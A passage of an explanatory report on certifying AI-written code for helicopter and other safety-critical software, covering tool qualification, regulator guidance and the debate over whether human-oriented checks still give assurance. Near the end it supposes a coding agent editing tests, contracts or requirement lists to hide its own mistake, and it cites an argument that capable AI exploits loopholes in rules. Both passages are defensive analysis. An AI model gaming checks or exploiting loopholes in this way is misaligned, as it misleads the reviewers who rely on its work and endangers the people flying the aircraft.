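TQL-1 has 76 objectives, five more than level A sets for the flight software. Both cover how people develop the software, from requirements to tests. A language model doesn't fit this scheme, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can trace any of them to a requirement.

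TQL-5 looks more achievable. It has only 14 objectives and treats the tool as a black box, so it requires no evidence of how the tool was built. The team still has to state what the tool will detect and show that it does so, and a claim such as "finds every departure from the requirements" is very hard to demonstrate for a language model. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) points out that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the output substantially. The same prompt can also give different answers on different days, and *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, 2025) cites this nondeterminism as a reason for careful human oversight.

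The qualification also covers the tool only as the team used it during qualification. DoD's draft guide *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* warns that AI-based programming tools can change their behaviour silently when a supplier updates them. A team could avoid this by keeping a frozen model on its own computers, but it would still have to show what the model reliably detects. Seres, whose firm sells AI tools for this kind of work, calls qualification "currently not feasible" for language models. His slides don't argue the point at length, but the difficulties above make it believable.

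That leaves the last row of the table. The helicopter's makers can use an unqualified model if they verify firing permission as fully as if a stranger had written it, with independence wherever level A requires it. Seres adds that they need to record which items a model produced and whether a person has reviewed each one, since an unmarked item could miss the check that justified using the tool.

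If verification makes up 60 per cent of the cost of a level A function, code that costs nothing to write saves at most 40 per cent. Teams will therefore want AI to do the verification too. But a second model whose approval replaces a person's is also a tool that needs qualification. A third model added to check the second would need it as well, so the final check has to be done by a person or a qualified tool.

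A qualified tool seems the more promising of the two. DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. Provers and coverage analysers perform narrow tasks that engineers can specify, and they can be built to give the same result every time. A qualified prover could check firing permission against its contract without the model having to be qualified. It would find the 200-millisecond problem only if the contract specified how to handle old readings. The same limitation allowed the FrodoKEM encoder to pass its proof.

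### What regulators have said about AI-written code

The FAA, which regulates civil aviation in the United States, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software meets the rules, but not the only way. Its circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), is not mandatory. EASA, the European Union's regulator, takes the same approach in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, whose technical content is harmonised with the FAA's as far as practicable. An applicant could therefore propose a different kind of evidence for AI-written code, but would have to persuade the authority to accept it.

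As of October 2026, the FAA appears to have no rule specifically about airborne code written by AI. The closest thing is a planned policy statement, announced with its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency expected to issue the statement towards the end of 2024. It would tell applicants to disclose any plan to use AI in their systems "or in the development of documents", and to discuss a path to certification early. Disclosure doesn't settle how much evidence is enough for certification.

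*BWB and AI*, a 2026 blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, finds no FAA rule or circular for judging an aircraft design produced with AI. It expects the agency to treat the AI's output as final design data that must meet the existing safety requirements. If the FAA took the same view of software, the helicopter's makers would have to meet only the usual DO-178C objectives.

### Rules for models inside the product

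Much of what authorities publish about AI concerns trained models that are part of the aircraft or machine, rather than code written by AI. An FAA presentation (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes how Collins Aerospace worked with the FAA for over a year on its first certifiable machine-learning component, which calculates the best cruising altitude. The company deliberately chose a modest component to test the route to certification.

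Industrial safety standards are following a similar course. IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronics. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 post to the System Safety mailing list, the people the writer knows who are revising the standard see no way for a neural network to meet its software requirements. Many of them are drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to enclose such networks in critical systems.

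None of this applies to the firing-permission function. A model wrote it, but it is ordinary code that an engineer can read line by line, and it doesn't change after release. The weights files in Lockheed Martin's radar updates belong to the other category.

### The Pentagon's draft ban

The Pentagon's draft guide is much stricter than the FAA. It says software tied to life, safety or weapons "must follow formal methods and certified workflows", and that generative AI should not produce executable logic for it. AI may help people review logs and documents, or criticise human-written code. Under this guidance, the helicopter's makers couldn't have the model write the firing-permission code, however thoroughly they checked the result.

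The guide has limited force. It is still marked as a draft, and it leaves fully autonomous agents to later guidance. Its requirement for formal methods also goes beyond MIL-STD-882E. A companion guide from the Department of War (DoW, the Pentagon's current name), *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, covers agents. It requires security authorisation for AI tools, which is separate from whether their code is safe. The newest document, DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026, and its stated purpose is software modernisation and reuse.

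A ban would also be hard to enforce. Jama Software cites a 2025 survey by the security firm Black Duck of 785 developers, which found that 89 per cent of embedded software teams used AI coding assistants. About a quarter of organisations prohibited them, and in most of those, developers said they used them anyway. A military customer that relies on the ban alone could end up with AI-written code that nobody has labelled or given extra checks. The customer would be safer assuming that a model might have written any of the delivered code.

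### Britain and the car industry

Some existing practices would work for AI-written code without any new rule. The static analysis that Britain's Ministry of Defence requested for the C-130J could also examine a model's code. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires engineers to trace each safety requirement back to its source and forward into the software's design. Someone would have to justify the 200 milliseconds under that rule too. An analysis tool applies the MISRA rules to a model's code as it does to a person's. These are all conditions on the code and its records, and they don't settle whether AI should write it.

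### Grading the tasks instead of banning the tool

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), presented at the SAE World Congress in April, examines how language models could be used throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems, not only in coding. Thomas and Wagner take a position between a ban and ordinary use, concluding that the models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without safeguards. They also compare these safeguards with those engineers already use for older kinds of automation.

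Thomas and Wagner classify each use by its potential impact, the model's autonomy, and how observable its output is. Otten and colleagues, at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe, proposed a similar scheme two months earlier that used only the first two criteria. They distinguish four levels of autonomy, from a model that improves an engineer's own text to one whose output goes straight into use. The first two columns below follow their examples, and the third adds an illustration of why observability matters.

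| Task given to the model | Risk class | How a mistake might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and formatting documents | Minimal | A reader can usually compare the result with the original |
| Checking requirements for contradictions | Low | A contradiction the model missed leaves nothing to see |
| Drafting requirements or test cases | Medium | A test that can't fail looks like one that passed |
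| Producing control logic or verification results with little supervision | High | The number 200 looks like any other number in the code |

The second row suggests that the third dimension is worth having. A model that checks requirements changes nothing in the product, but if the engineers stop looking for contradictions themselves, any that the model misses go straight through to the code. A model that writes code full of compiler errors affects the product more but causes little danger, because everyone can see the errors.

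The autonomy level can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. If an engineer who must approve every change approves forty a day without comment, as can happen when review falls behind, the model is close to fully automated, even though it officially only makes suggestions. Thomas and Wagner examine the psychology of both over-reliance on these tools and unwarranted rejection of them. A grading scheme therefore needs to measure what reviewers actually do, such as how many planted errors they catch.

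### Whether the older practice carries over

Engineers disagree about whether checks designed for human programmers give the same assurance when a model writes the code. One view is that assurance depends on the product, whoever wrote it. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose internal workings nobody has certified, if qualified people verify the output within an approved process. A speaker quoted by Autonomy Global on the Collins project said that his company judges a feature by what it does and how it affects safety, "not by its implementation choice". He was talking about a trained model inside an aircraft, but the principle is easier to apply to ordinary code, which people can inspect.

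The opposing view is that the evidence safety standards require assumes human authors who understand the design and can answer for it. *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that if you ask anyone whether code written by a language model can meet the standards, "the quick answer is 'no'".

There is a good argument for that answer. Testing can't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so DO-178C relies heavily on evidence about the process. A reviewer's signature has value partly because the reviewer could question the author, who had thought about the problem and could give reasons. Nobody on the helicopter team thought about the 200-millisecond figure. If the reviewer asks the model for a reason, it will generate one, but that reason may be unrelated to how it produced the number.

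Human authorship doesn't guarantee a good record either. *AI as Consumer and Participant* describes how engineers often reconstruct the reasons for a design as the certification review approaches, instead of recording them when they make the decision. It proposes that a named person take responsibility for every entry in the engineering records, including those that a model drafted. The proposal explicitly excludes the certified software, however, so it supports AI-written level A code only indirectly.

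The first side seems right about what the rules allow. DO-178C exempts a tool from qualification when people independently verify its output, however the tool works. The second side has the stronger argument about how much the checks are worth. People who write or prove code often notice problems that no check covers, as the engineers who wrote the SHOLIS proofs did. If a model writes and proves the code, a person has to gain that understanding some other way, and quickly reading the finished code is a poor substitute.

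A project could preserve the understanding by having a named engineer explain each level A function to an independent reviewer, without help from the model, before accepting it. The reviewer would ask what the function does when an input is late, missing or absurd. An engineer who couldn't account for the 200 milliseconds would have to find the reason for it, and the derived requirement would reach the safety assessment. This would take hours for each function, which is practical for a few critical functions but not for a million lines of code.

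### The code and the system that wrote it

A separate question is whether these engineering methods could make an AI system itself trustworthy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI were making "one of the dumbest mistakes" by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how AI systems should behave in various applications and which errors are tolerable.

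Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as reporting a quantity at a set interval in milliseconds and within a given margin of error. They understood the parts well enough to predict test results, and they compared those predictions with large amounts of data.

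Byrnes thinks nobody could write such a specification for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. In 1994, Jeff Bezos had no document describing how to run a cloud computing business, because the business didn't exist yet. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it would do things its makers had not thought of.

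Byrnes argues that if engineers listed only what a capable system must not do, such as break the law, and held it to the letter of that list, it would find loopholes, however long the list was. If they could make it follow the spirit of the list, one line telling it not to do bad things would be enough.

He still sees the engineering methods as the minimum for an AGI acting in the world for the first time, since, like the solar probe, it would get no second chance. He admits he doesn't know how to apply them, and guesses that the specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions.

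A commenter on the post proposed aiming first for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to a car that works 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. Another commenter noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their current models and keep lengthening them. This gives Achiam's proposal some support for today's systems, even if Byrnes is right about future ones.

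Firing permission is on the easy side of this divide. It has four inputs (an angle, its age and two triggers) and one output, and engineers can state the correct output for every combination of inputs. Once they have specified how to treat old readings, they can prove that the code meets the specification. Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to such a function, but proving the code correct doesn't show whether the AI that wrote it would behave well as an autonomous agent.

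An agent that writes the firing-permission code and can also edit the tests, the contract or the list of derived requirements could change them all to match its mistake. The helicopter's makers can avoid having to trust the agent by preventing it from editing those files, as Vero did with its specifications.
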